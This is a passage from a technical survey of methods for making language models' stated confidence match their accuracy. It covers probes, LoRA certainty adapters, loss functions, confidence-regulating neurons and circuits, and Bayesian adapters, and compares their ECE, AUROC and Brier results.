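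An operator therefore can't swap one readout for the other and keep the same threshold. The training target also has to come from a source tied to correctness, because making the model's existing ratings more varied would mainly strengthen a signal about commitment.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the two signals inside three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, one linear probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and its predictions had a 0.80 correlation with the actual rate. Another probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

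They conclude that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately, but right angles are weaker evidence for this than they appear. If the probes have weights $u$ and $v$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the model's activations, the covariance between the probes' outputs is

$$u^{\top} \Sigma\, v,$$

which can be large even when $u^{\top}v$ is zero. Two probes at right angles can therefore still give similar confidences. Their practical result doesn't depend on this argument. A procedure that reads the accuracy probe and then shifts the model's activations until the stated number matches it reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

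Miao and Ungar also compared asking for confidence alone with asking for an answer and a confidence together. The directions for high accuracy and high stated confidence were weakly aligned when the model was asked for confidence alone, with a cosine of up to 0.26. They were opposed when it was asked for both, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Asking for both at once also lowered accuracy, and it appears to make the stated number worse too.

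### IBM's certainty adapter

*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes a LoRA adapter that IBM released for its 8-billion-parameter model Granite 3.2. The base model first writes its answer. The operator then appends a marker that opens a turn for a role called "certainty", and the adapted model writes one of ten values: 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. A limit of three tokens stops it from adding anything else.

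IBM first trained a calibrator with a method that Shen and colleagues published in 2024. In this method, an auxiliary network learns from many tasks how to correct a language model's probabilities on new tasks. IBM then fine-tuned the adapter to write the number that the calibrator would give. The training data came from 20 public collections, including trivia, reading comprehension, common-sense questions, medical exams and mathematics problems.

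Rounding a calibrated confidence to the nearest of the ten values adds very little to the expected Brier score. The nearest value is never more than 5 percentage points away, so the increase is at most 0.05², or 0.0025. The restriction matters more to someone who needs to tell 95% from 99.9%, because both are rounded to 95%.

IBM tested the adapter on MMLU, which was not in the training data. The average ECE across subjects was 0.064, compared with 0.20 for the base model, and the ECE for the worst subject was 0.10, compared with 0.60. Some of the training datasets also consist of multiple-choice exam questions, so MMLU was not very different from the training data.

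This test evaluated confidence only by ECE. An adapter could get a low ECE in every subject by stating the same confidence for all questions in that subject, say 55% for law and 85% for biology. AUROC within each subject would show whether the adapter's confidence also distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

Danilevsky and colleagues acknowledge some other limits. A reply such as "I don't know" tends to get a very low certainty, because a grader counts it as incorrect even when it is appropriate. When the model answers from documents, the certainty also reflects the model's own knowledge. It can therefore be high for a correct answer that appears in none of the documents, so it cannot replace checking citations. The scores apply only to answers from Granite 3.2 8B itself, with or without the adapter.

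The adapter can also give a certainty from the question alone, before the model answers. The number then appears in the conversation before the answer, so it could change the answer. In the *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct* model card, IBM tells operators to remove the number before the base model continues.

The scores are specific to one model, so each new model needs its own adapter. IBM's *Granite Core Library* now provides adapters for Granite 4.0 Micro and for the 3-, 8- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Granite 4.1, and IBM describes their scores as calibrated in the same sense. IBM's earlier collection, *rag-intrinsics-lib*, offers the certainty adapter as both an ordinary LoRA and an activated LoRA.

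### Why a trained model may write only two numbers

Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B on a simpler target before using probes to produce targets. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the target was roughly the share of correct answers, from 5% if none were correct to 95% if all ten were. The adapter then learned to write the model's most common answer followed by this number.

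The first version failed because Cacioli, to avoid training on false statements, kept only the 1,107 questions for which the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all of these had a high target, so the model learned to write a high number whatever the question, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Training on all 2,000 questions, including those for which the most common answer was wrong, raised AUROC to 0.774. A control with the same targets shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from matching targets to questions, not from practice with the format.

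The better version still almost always wrote either 5% or 95%. On 1,000 new questions, it wrote 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498, of which 77.1% were right. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18. Relabelling the two groups as 22% and 77% would remove nearly all of that error.

Ordinary fine-tuning produces this result because it makes each target text more probable. For a group of answers that the adapter can't tell apart, it therefore learns how often each number occurs as a target. If 70% of the targets in a group are "95%" and the rest are "5%", it learns to give "95%" a probability of 0.7 and "5%" 0.3. Greedy decoding then selects the more probable number, 95%, for every answer in the group. In Cacioli's data, 84.6% of the questions had targets at one of the two extremes, because the model tended to get a question right either every time or never.

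The information about the middle isn't lost, because it remains in the probabilities of the two numbers. Their weighted average is

$$0.7 \times 95\% + 0.3 \times 5\% = 68\%,$$

which is close to the average target a program would want. A program with access to the token probabilities can compute this average. Someone who reads the chat sees only "95%".

Training also changed the answers. Accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, and to 49.6% in the filtered version. The filtered version was trained only on questions where the model's usual answer was right, so learning to repeat false answers can't be the main cause. More likely, accuracy fell because the training loss covered the words of the answer as well as the number, and the adapter was active while the model answered. Letting the base model write the answers would have avoided this drop in accuracy.

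### Probe-targeted fine-tuning

*Making LLMs Say What They Know*, a 2026 preprint also by Cacioli, replaces the two-sided targets with the output of a linear probe, which learns to predict from the model's hidden states whether an answer is correct. The probe's predictions vary smoothly, so one answer might get a target of 62% and another 81%. A LoRA adapter then learns to write these numbers. It changes the matrices that produce the attention keys, the matrices that combine the attention outputs, and the three matrices in each feed-forward block. It leaves the query and value matrices and the final output matrix unchanged.

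Cacioli tested the method on eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, school mathematics and science questions. Before training, the models' average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%, while probes on seven of the eight separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88. After training, the stated confidence of the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate them.

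These percentages may make the results look better than they are. Cacioli's earlier paper calculates a similar figure by dividing one AUROC by another, so 0.774 over 0.999 gives 77.5%. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, so by this measure a model that guessed would "recover" 62.5% of a probe with an AUROC of 0.8. If the new percentages work the same way, 91% of such a probe means an AUROC of 0.73, which is about three quarters of the way from guessing to the probe. The AUROCs themselves are easier to interpret. Averaged over six training runs each, they were 0.836 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, 0.801 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.771 for Mistral 7B. If you pair a right answer from the Llama model with a wrong one, the wrong one ranks higher about one time in six.

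The adapter can score more than 100%, outperforming the probe it was trained to imitate, because it can change the calculation in many layers, whereas the probe only takes a fixed linear combination of a hidden state's features. Training on thousands of imperfect targets also averages out some of the probe's random errors.

The larger models were harder to train. At 70 billion parameters, training in two stages closed 66% of the gap between stated confidence and the probe, with an AUROC of 0.797. This result is for what Cacioli calls the logit readout, which uses the probabilities of all the possible confidence tokens instead of the number the model writes. The readout also worked in the cases where the written number failed, and it did better than the probe on the mathematics questions, with an AUROC of 0.862. A program that can see token probabilities can use this readout, but a person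 in a chat window sees only the written number, which may be less informative. The best reported ECE, 0.042, also required Platt scaling after training.

In the preprint, Cacioli argues that the untrained models contain the necessary information, but that it doesn't reach the position where they write the number. As evidence, Cacioli copied internal states at that position from one run of a model into another, a technique called activation patching. The copied states had effects of 91% in one direction and 89% in the other, while copying at a position in the middle of the question had no effect beyond chance. Two other works have findings consistent with this. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training sharpened the signal for low, middle or high confidence in the late layers, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) identified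 circuits that inflate the stated number.

The patching experiment also left 83% of the answers unchanged, which the preprint presents as evidence that the copied states affect confidence more than answers. This figure measures the effect of patching, which still changed 17% of the answers, and not how many answers the adapter changes. Leaving the query and value matrices alone doesn't guarantee unchanged answers either, so an operator who wants the same answers still has to let the base model finish answering before switching the adapter on, as IBM does.

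### Labels, teachers and self-judgement as targets

A stated confidence can learn from the right-or-wrong grades directly if the loss allows for values in between. *ConfTuner* (2025) takes the probability $\pi(c)$ that the model gives to each possible confidence $c$ and computes a Brier score weighted by these probabilities, where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_c \pi(c)\,(c - y)^2.$$

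For a group of answers that the model can't tell apart, the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to the share of correct answers. If 70% of the group is correct, the model learns to write 70%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labels "0%" and "100%" uses the same grades and differs only in the loss, but it would have taught the model to write 100%.

A calibrator or probe does this averaging beforehand. It turns many grades into one confidence score per answer, and ordinary fine-tuning can then teach the model to write that score. The calibrator or probe can also score ungraded answers, so the adapter can train on more examples than there are grades. However, the adapter also learns the mistakes in these scores, including any caused by grading errors.

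Training on the model's own judgement of its answers requires no grades. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, 2026) trains the model to state a confidence based on the probability that the frozen model gives to "True" when judging its answer. Many models label almost any plausible answer "True", so the method compares this probability with those for alternative answers that the model generates. For example, the probability of "True" might be 0.95 for "James Monroe", 0.90 for "Thomas Jefferson" and 0.85 for "James Madison". One simple way to compare them is to divide each by their total, which reduces Monroe's 0.95 to 0.35.

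Hedna's method, SECL, trains while the model is in use. When a detector finds a change in the kind of question arriving, SECL trains the adapter on 50 questions, updating it only when the stated number and the target are far enough apart. Across four small models, SECL lowered ECE by 56% to 78% while training on 6% to 26% of the questions. The stated numbers became better calibrated than the self-judgements used to train them.

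SECL is hard to rely on for two reasons. The adapted model writes the answers outside the training bursts, so the answers can change. The adapter also keeps changing, so a test of last month's version is weak evidence of how often answers given 70% confidence are right today. Hedna also notes that the quality of the self-judgement limits the improvement, and that improving calibration can worsen the separation between right and wrong answers. The training uses no grades, so nothing in it corrects a model that judges its own false answers to be true.

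| Target for the stated number | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grade of each answer | Graded answers and a loss that allows middle values | Ordinary fine-tuning on grades teaches extreme numbers |
| A calibrator's score | Graded answers from many tasks | The adapter copies the calibrator's errors |
| A probe's score | Graded answers and access to hidden states | The adapter copies the probe's blind spots |
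| The model's own self-judgement | No grades | Confident mistakes get high targets |

The published results don't show which target is best, because each experiment used different models, questions and readouts. For a developer who already has graded answers, training on the grades with a suitable loss is the natural first choice because it has the fewest steps where errors can enter. A teacher is worth the extra work if ungraded answers far outnumber graded ones.

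Supervised training of this kind can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model produces. A model that writes 95% nearly every time rarely writes 40%, so it gets few chances to learn when 40% would have been right. The paper's method, CalibSFT, first uses supervised fine-tuning to change which numbers the model tends to write.

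### How the prompt changes the measurement

Anyone who claims that a trained number beats token probability has to say how they measured the token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang tested how much the measurement method matters, without training anything. They used all 20 combinations of five models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. Each model wrote an answer and a stated confidence in reply to a single prompt. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability.

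The first of the three contexts was the bare question followed by "Answer:". The second moved "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply. The third was the prompt that had produced the answer. That prompt asked the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right.

In the bare context, the average token probability was 0.149, with an AUROC of 0.568. In the original prompt, the same answers had an average of 0.732 and an AUROC of 0.757. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, which was higher than token probability's in the bare context but lower than in the original prompt. Counting only clear differences, the better readout changed in 8 of the 20 combinations. Changing the prompt raised token probability's AUROC by 0.19, nearly as much as the 0.22 rise that Cacioli got by training Gemma 3 4B.

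Most of the shift came from the instructions. Moving "Answer:" made little difference, but replacing the plain question with an instruction to give only a short answer was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence. Describing a baseline prompt only as one that "did not ask for confidence" therefore omits the most important detail, which is how the prompt told the model to answer. With lettered options, where the model has to reply with a single letter anyway, the effect on AUROC was much smaller and the same readout was always better.

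Judgements based on ECE also depended on the model's accuracy. Token probabilities were too low in the bare context and too high in the original prompt, so a model with low accuracy looked better calibrated in the bare context, and one with high accuracy usually looked better in the original prompt. Stricter grading, which required an exact match with the reference, lowered measured accuracy by about 11 points. This changed the difference in ECE between the two readouts by 0.181 in the bare context but by only 0.005 in the original prompt.

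A model's stated confidence can depend more on how an answer is worded than on whether it is correct. When Kim and Kang gave models an answer to rate, the standard form of a correct answer got 11 points more confidence than another accepted form of the same answer, while a correct answer got only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. An adapter trained on a single phrasing of each answer could easily learn the same sensitivity to wording, and a test with several phrasings would reveal it.

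To make such comparisons meaningful, Kim and Kang ask researchers to publish the full prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer. When researchers read token probabilities, Kim and Kang also ask for the full text before the answer and an account of how the probabilities were combined. They ask every study to report its grading rule, answer format, method for computing ECE, and AUROC alongside ECE. A claim that one readout is better should include intervals computed on the same answers. If the model rates an answer from elsewhere, the report should give that answer's source and exact wording.

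The fair baseline for a trained adapter is the untrained model's confidence in the same answers, measured with the prompt that works best for the untrained model. The developer should then set any threshold using the prompt that users will get. A threshold of 0.7 on token probability would reject most answers in the bare context but accept most of the same answers in the original prompt.

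## Choosing which parameters to train

An ordinary LoRA adapter modifies the same matrices in every layer, whether or not they have much effect on confidence. If some parts of the network determine the confidence without affecting the answer, a developer could train only those parts. This might take fewer parameters, and the model might keep its answers even with the trained weights always active.

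### Neurons that act like a temperature

Some neurons in the last layer come close to this description. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward block, with a fixed output vector and an activation that depends on the input. The block multiplies the two and adds the result to the hidden state. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", whose output vectors are unusually long but have almost no direct effect on the scores of possible next tokens. They looked for an indirect effect because training penalises large weights, so a long vector that did nothing should have shrunk.

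Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a standard length before the output matrix turns it into scores. They write almost entirely into directions of the hidden state that the output matrix gives almost no weight to, about a dozen out of 768 in GPT-2 Small. This makes the hidden state longer without changing the part that the output matrix uses, so the normalisation then shrinks that part along with the rest.

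Let $h$ be the hidden state, $W_U$ the output matrix and $z$ the scores. Suppose a neuron adds an amount $b$ in a direction $n$ that is at right angles to $h$ and that the output matrix ignores completely, so $W_U n = 0$. Leaving out constant factors, the new scores are

$$z' = W_U \frac{h + bn}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + b^2}} = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + b^2}} \; z.$$

If the hidden state has length 3 and the neuron adds 4, the new length is 5 and every score shrinks to three fifths of its value. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the top token's probability falls from 67% to 54%. This is temperature scaling with a temperature of 5/3, except that the model sets a separate temperature for each token.

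To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's loss changed on ordinary web text. They repeated the measurement while holding the scale of the normalisation constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements were about the same. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, the effect was much smaller when the scale could not change, so most of the effect came through the normalisation. In LLaMA-2 7B, fixing entropy neurons changed how spread out the probabilities were but rarely changed the top token.

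One of the six neurons seems to work as a hedge. It slightly lowers the model's confidence when the next token is easy to predict, and it prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The effect was strongest on repeated text, where a model can predict the second copy of a passage from the first. When Stolfo and colleagues kept this neuron's activation from rising above its average on the first copy, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell by up to 70%.

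In some other models, these neurons' effects on confidence and on the answer are harder to separate. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The rest of the effect could change the tokens' ranking. The experiments measured next-token prediction, not question answering, so they don't show whether the neurons respond to signs that an answer is wrong.

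Stolfo and colleagues did not train the neurons, but a developer could train their input weights, which determine when they become active, and keep their output vectors frozen. The six neurons in GPT-2 Small have 4,608 input weights in total. No attention layer follows the last feed-forward block, where the neurons are, so the change could affect later tokens only by changing which token the model writes. If the output matrix mapped the neurons' output vectors exactly to zero, the top token would never change, so greedy answers would stay the same even with the trained weights always on.

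Training entropy neurons would probably not improve much on existing methods. The linear version of Xie and colleagues' adaptive temperature scaling, which has about 4,000 parameters, also sets a temperature for each token from the model's internal state. Like any temperature change, adjusting entropy neurons can't correct a stated confidence under greedy decoding, because the same number still has the highest score.

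### Circuits behind an inflated number

Correcting a stated confidence requires changing which number the model prefers. Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that favour high numbers, using 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and left every other word of the conversation unchanged. They measured the model's preference for high confidence as the average score of numbers such as 80 and 90 minus the average score of numbers such as 10 and 20.

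For the search, they kept only cases where this preference for high numbers fell sharply after the replacement. They treated the network as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component to the input of another, and estimated how much each edge contributed to the fall. The top 3,000 edges, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and were largely the same across three sets of questions.

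Qwen was more confident in its own answers than in substituted ones, even when the substitute was correct, so the circuit doesn't seem to detect whether an answer is true. For example, Qwen answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the correct answer was "politician". Over many such cases, replacing Qwen's answer with the correct one lowered the preference for high numbers by 8.50 on average. A plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase, such as "board game", by 8.68. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence follows a model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

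Zhao and colleagues then weakened the ten highest-ranked components while the model generated its confidence number. In mean ablation, they replaced each component's output with its average from conversations containing the substituted answers. In steering, they subtracted a fixed vector, scaled by an adjustable strength. Neither method could change the answer, because the model had already finished it.

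On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, steering lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111. Mean ablation lowered Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018, which looks nearly perfect. The Brier scores for Llama are less encouraging:

| Intervention on Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, strength 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
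| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |

The two settings with the lowest ECE have a worse Brier score than steering at strength 0.5. A model that was right 20% of the time and always stated 20% would have a Brier score of 0.160 and an ECE of zero, so mean ablation may have made Llama state nearly the same confidence for every answer. The 20% was inferred from the Brier score, so the match is suggestive but not an independent check.

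A second argument doesn't depend on the accuracy. The calibration part of the Brier score is at least the square of the ECE. For steering at strength 0.5, that square is 0.004, which leaves at most about 0.142 for the refinement part. For mean ablation, the calibration part is probably well below 0.001, so nearly all of the Brier score of 0.161 is refinement. Mean ablation, the stronger intervention, therefore seems to have made the confidences worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, although it brought their average closer to the accuracy.

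If most of the improvement comes from lowering confidence in general, adjusting the confidence score after the model produces it should work about as well. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fitting standard corrections on half of the graded answers and evaluating them on the other half. Two-parameter Platt scaling gave a lower ECE than the best circuit intervention in all four combinations of model and dataset. On PopQA, it brought Llama's ECE to 0.008. Zhao and colleagues present their interventions as evidence about how the model produces its confidence and don't claim that they calibrate better than such corrections.

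It is also unclear whether a developer could alter these components permanently without changing the answers. Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit that retrieves the answer in Qwen and compared its ten highest-ranked components with those of the confidence circuit. The overlap was 0.18 (shared components divided by the total number of distinct components in the two lists), which means the lists shared three components. The circuits are mostly different, but they overlap too much to guarantee that the answers would stay the same.

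Steering subtracts the same vector for every question, so it is poorly suited to lowering confidence in only some answers. Training the components' weights on graded answers could in principle make the change depend on the question, but Zhao and colleagues did not try this. It would work only if signs of correctness reach those components, and the experiment with substituted answers gives some reason to doubt that they do.

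### Lowering confidence only when the answer looks wrong

One way around this problem is to use a probe to detect signs of correctness, and to control the intervention with those signs. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer and then "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it was confident. Qwen3-4B wrote "yes" for 97.5% of its answers.

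A probe in the middle of the network estimates the probability that a confident answer is wrong. If this probability $s$ is at least 0.5, the method rescales the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers. (An attention head is one of the parallel units through which a layer collects information from earlier tokens.) If a head's output is $o$, its new output is

$$o' = \bigl(1 + (g - 1)s\bigr)\,o,$$

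where $g$ is a number learned for that head. At $g = 1$ nothing changes, and at $g = 0$ a probe score of 0.9 removes 90% of the output. Qwen has 128 such numbers, and the rest of the model stays frozen. Training pushes wrong answers from "yes" towards "no" and penalises any large loss of confidence in right answers. The rescaling happens only on the fixed text between the answer and the "yes" or "no", so it can't change the answer.

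Applied at the last token before the "yes" or "no", the method changed 82.2% of Qwen's wrong "yes" reports to "no", along with 10.8% of its correct ones. AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.903, and ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.117. If 750 of 1,000 confident answers were right, these rates would leave 713 answers marked "yes", and about 94% of those would be right, compared with 75% before. However, 81 correct answers would be changed to "no".

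Applying the method at five earlier tokens instead reduced the loss of correct "yes" reports to 5.1% and ECE to 0.092, but corrected only 63.3% of the wrong "yes" reports. The results were weaker for Gemma3-4B, where the method corrected 52.5% of wrong "yes" reports at the last token and only 9.5% at the five earlier tokens.

The large rise in AUROC probably comes from the probe rather than the 128 trained numbers. The probe had already learned to tell wrong confident answers from right ones, and the attention heads only had to turn its output into a "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues compared the method with steering by a fixed vector, which had almost no effect, but not with reporting the probe's own score on the same test questions. An operator who can read the hidden states could use that score directly, so rescaling the heads is useful mainly when the model itself has to write the "yes"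 or "no".

### Restricting an adapter to a few directions

A developer can also leave the adapter where it is and restrict the changes it can make to the hidden state. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* does this with a method called DART, based on the idea that a model's confidence in its answer should be lower when a question has several meanings. For instance, "John and Anna are married" may mean that they are married to each other or to different people. The researchers collected ambiguous sentences and rewrites that make the meaning clear. For each of four types of ambiguity, they averaged the difference between the model's hidden states for the two versions to get one direction.

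DART trains a LoRA adapter on questions with correct answers and penalises changes to the hidden state outside the space that these four directions span. Let $h_0$ and $h$ be the hidden states at the chosen layer before and after adaptation, and let $P$ be the projection onto that space. If $p$ is the probability that the adapted model gives to the correct answer, the loss for one question is

$$(1 - p)(-\log p) + p \, \lVert (I - P)(h - h_0) \rVert^2.$$

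The first term is the usual training loss, with a weight that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer. When the model gives that answer a probability of $p = 0.9$, the weight is 0.1. DART therefore mostly stops pushing such probabilities towards 1, while ordinary fine-tuning continues. This weighting alone might reduce overconfidence, even if the four directions were unrelated to ambiguity.

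A control with random directions tests this possibility. It uses the same loss and the same number of directions, so any difference between it and DART should come from the choice of directions. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a set of questions that often have more than one reading:

| Method | Smooth ECE | AUC-EURO | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
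| Steering along an ambiguity direction | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Smooth ECE is a version of ECE that doesn't require grouping answers. AUC-EURO measures how useful the confidence is for decisions (higher is better), and F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

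Ordinary LoRA accounts for 92% of the fall in calibration error (0.416 of 0.453). The ambiguity directions seem to matter for the rest, because random directions did slightly worse than ordinary LoRA. But AUC-EURO is nearly the same for all three adapters, so the better calibration hardly made the confidence more useful for decisions. DART also beat random directions on MMLU and TruthfulQA.

These adapters don't preserve the answers. F1 rose from 0.554 to 0.596 with DART, so some answers must have changed. This is expected, because the training rewards correct answers and the adapter is active while the model writes. DART had lower calibration error than ordinary LoRA but improved the answers less.

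All figures in the table use the probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. DART's gains were generally smaller for stated confidence. Corrections such as Platt scaling also removed much of the calibration error without any adapter, though combining them with LoRA or DART often improved the result further.

### Learning which parts of an adapter to use

DART's four directions come from an analysis made before training. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, instead let the training determine how much of the adapter to use. A rank-8 adapter is the sum of eight pieces, each the product of one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. Their method, DALorRA, puts a random switch on each piece:

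$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{8} z_j \, b_j a_j.$$

The switch $z_j$ is 1 with a learned probability and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the usual loss over random settings of the switches, plus a KL term that keeps each probability near a preset value. The switches add 520 parameters to an adapter of about 4.5 million.

To answer a question, DALorRA draws ten random settings of the switches and averages the ten predictions. If seven of the resulting models give option B a probability of 90% and the other three give it 20%, the average is 69%. Confidence is therefore lower when the ten models disagree.

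Other Bayesian adapters, which also treat part of the adapter as uncertain, put the randomness in the weights themselves. BLoB learns an average and a spread for every entry of $A$, which takes about 2.1 million extra parameters. Laplace-LoRA estimates the spread after ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with these ECEs on four multiple-choice or true-or-false tests:

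| Method | WinoGrande (small) | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.170 | 0.164 | 0.098 | 0.087 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.042 | 0.093 | 0.089 | 0.019 |
| BLoB | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| DALorRA | 0.078 | 0.056 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| DALorRA without sampling | 0.140 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.033 |

DALorRA's accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary LoRA's on all four tests. It added far fewer parameters than BLoB and had a lower ECE, but the differences in ECE are small, and the ARC-Challenge test has only 299 questions.

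A control with random masks shows that learning the switches helps. Zhang and colleagues turned off a fixed number of pieces at random in each training step and again averaged ten predictions. This did worse than DALorRA even with the best number of pieces turned off. The best number also varied from task to task, and learning the probabilities removes the need to search for it.

Much of the improvement can come from averaging the ten predictions, however. The last row of the table shows the results of a single prediction, with each random switch replaced by its learned probability. This keeps about 90% of the improvement over ordinary LoRA on OpenBookQA, but only a third on WinoGrande. Averaging is also slow, and DALorRA took between four and eight times as long as ordinary LoRA to answer the test questions.

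Like DART, DALorRA trains the model to give correct answers, so it doesn't keep the base model's answers. It reduces the overconfidence that fine-tuning for a task can cause, which is a different problem from calibrating a model whose answers must stay fixed. The switches might be useful for an adapter that only judges finished answers. With activated LoRA, they could replace the penalty that seems to have kept calibration tuning from overfitting, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

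### An early case from 2023

The idea that a few well-chosen parameters can improve calibration predates these methods. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on a task. They then learned a mask that selected fewer than 8,500 of its parameters, about 0.01%, and copied only the fine-tuned values of those parameters into the pre-trained model. They called this grafting.

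On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, grafting reduced ECE from 0.102 to 0.010, while accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%. When Panigrahi and colleagues started again from the pre-trained model and trained only the selected parameters, accuracy was 87.4% and ECE was 0.020. BitFit, which trains only the bias terms, had an ECE of 0.081.

This looks like good evidence for choosing parameters carefully, but BitFit trained about ten times as many parameters as the mask, so the mask's smaller size may explain part of the difference. Random selections of the same size as the mask recovered much less of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This shows that the choice of parameters mattered for the task, but doesn't establish that it mattered for calibration. Finding the mask also required a fully fine-tuned model, so it saved no training.

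Grafting also changed some answers. The grafted and fine-tuned models' labels matched on 95% of examples in single-sentence tasks and 89% in two-sentence tasks.

### Compared with an ordinary adapter

If the base model writes the answers, an ordinary adapter keeps them fixed. Choosing special parameters is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the confidence estimates or reduces the computing resources needed to train or run the model.

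For a developer who has graded answers, choosing parameters carefully probably improves calibration only a little. Much of the circuit interventions' effect is a general reduction in confidence, which Platt scaling achieves with two parameters. DART's directions improve calibration more than ordinary LoRA does, but they barely improve decisions. Better ranking would be a stronger reason to choose parameters carefully, but the largest gain in ranking came from Li and colleagues' method, where the probe had already produced most of the improvement.

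The choice of matrices may not matter much either. DART trains the query and value matrices, which probe-targeted fine-tuning leaves frozen, and both methods improved confidence. An adapter in one place can affect everything computed after it, so training adapters in many different places may produce the same result.

These comparisons are indirect because they involve different models, tasks and readouts. A fairer test would train three adapters of the same size on one graded set, with the base model writing all the answers. One adapter would go into the components of the confidence circuit, another into randomly chosen components in the same layers, and the third would be spread across the whole network. If the first had a clearly higher AUROC than the other two, searching for the circuit would be worthwhile. Until such a test shows that a particular subset works better, an ordinary adapter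 that is active only after the answer is the better default, because it requires no search and has already worked on free text.

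## What the trained confidence rests on and where it transfers

A tuned model could produce good confidence scores by evaluating each answer, or merely by learning which kinds of question the base model tends to get wrong. Kapoor and colleagues compare the second way to a person who speaks only English but can predict a friend's mistakes in foreign languages by keeping a record of how often the friend makes mistakes in each one.

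ECE and AUROC don't show whether a judge assesses each answer or only recognizes the question's topic. Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 history questions and 10 of 50 anatomy questions right. A judge that gives every history answer 0.8 and every anatomy answer 0.2, without reading the answers, has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.80. But it would give "James Monroe" and "Thomas Jefferson" the same confidence as answers to the same question, and it would have no basis for scoring an answer about chemistry.

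### Judging answers or recognising hard questions

To separate the two explanations, Kapoor and colleagues trained the adapter on the same questions and the grades of the base model's real answers, but replaced each answer with an incorrect option. The answers then had no connection with the grades, so the adapter could learn only from the questions. It did about as well as a probe trained on real answers, but clearly worse than the full method.

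The questions alone were enough to match a probe, so a trained confidence does not have to come from judging answers. Real answers improved it, so the full method does more than recognise hard questions. The questions may contribute slightly less than the experiment suggests, because the base model could already judge answers to some extent and training on spoiled data may not have removed all of that ability.

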